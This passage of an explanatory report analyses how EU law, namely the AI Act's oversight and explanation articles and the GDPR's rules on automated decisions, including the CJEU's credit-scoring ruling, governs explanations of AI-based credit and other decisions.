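The later dates for Article 14 come from the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The 2027 date covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. The 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and would probably apply to the clinic's program.

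Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that supplies the system. According to the text published by the European Commission, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly and stop the system, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

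The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the AI. This is a weak requirement because a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch or prescribe any type of explanation. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as something to take into account.

Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26 to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For credit scoring, this duty also applies from December 2027.

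### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

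In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet did not give her meaningful information about how it had reached the assessment.

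According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, adds that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is also insufficient. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

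A firm that considers some of this information a trade secret must still give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter, so a readable account of a surrogate model would not be enough if the real system had worked differently. The Court also considered the possibility that the firm had told the customer one result while its real profile of her showed another. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the explanation must cover any such discrepancy.

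By this standard, the bank's letter to the 58-year-old seems inadequate if the program counted his age against him. The letter truthfully states that a higher income would have led to approval, but it does not mention his age. A better letter would add that the program would have approved the same application from a 35-year-old, if that is true. This could give him grounds for a complaint, although it would not show how the bank treats older applicants in general.

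The European Commission has proposed reforms to the GDPR, including Article 22. The member states' governments dropped the changes to that article from their early 2026 draft, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The existing rules apply until the EU adopts a reform.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to some decisions in which a person takes part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not extend to AI used in critical infrastructure, or to a medical device that is high-risk only under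 product safety law.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC interprets this in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) to mean that the GDPR comes first. Article 86 would then matter most when a human overseer makes the final decision, since the GDPR's rule concerns solely automated decisions. But the GDPR may still apply if the overseer approves everything. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

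The amending law did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. Its effect before December 2027 is less clear, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then and a bank could argue that its system is not yet high-risk in law. Under another amended provision, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use have a 2030 deadline to comply. A bank with an old scoring system might therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it at all.

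Courts have already referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case over unpaid phone bills, in which the customer argues that the article covers the automatic calculation of his fees. Another referral, C-245/25, matters more for oversight. According to EU Law Radar, the referring court asks whether an expert's check of the AI's result satisfies the right to an explanation. An expert's approval would not tell the applicant which facts had affected that result.

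### Whether the law demands a causal explanation

None of these rules explicitly requires a causal model or a causal explanation, and Article 14 leaves the form of explanation open. Article 86 and the GDPR do require statements about how a decision came about, which are limited causal claims. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "The program used your income and your age, and both counted against you." This is a claim about what the program did, so the bank can support it by rerunning the program, without knowing what causes people to default.

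The Court's suggestion about different data comes closest to requiring a counterfactual explanation, but it is only a suggestion. It concerns the result of the calculation, so the bank does not have to work out what would happen if the applicant changed jobs to earn more. Readers may still take a sentence about different data as advice, as Tešić and Hahn's experiments showed, so the letter should make clear that the sentence describes how the program would have treated a different application.

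A bank could therefore meet its duty to explain each decision and still not know why its approval rates differ between groups. BEUC wants official guidelines requiring explanations to help people recognise discrimination and other breaches of the law. An accurate account of the program's inputs might be enough to reveal a direct effect. To recognise an effect that runs through income or loan size, an applicant would need figures for other applicants and a causal graph, which none of these provisions expressly entitles them to see.
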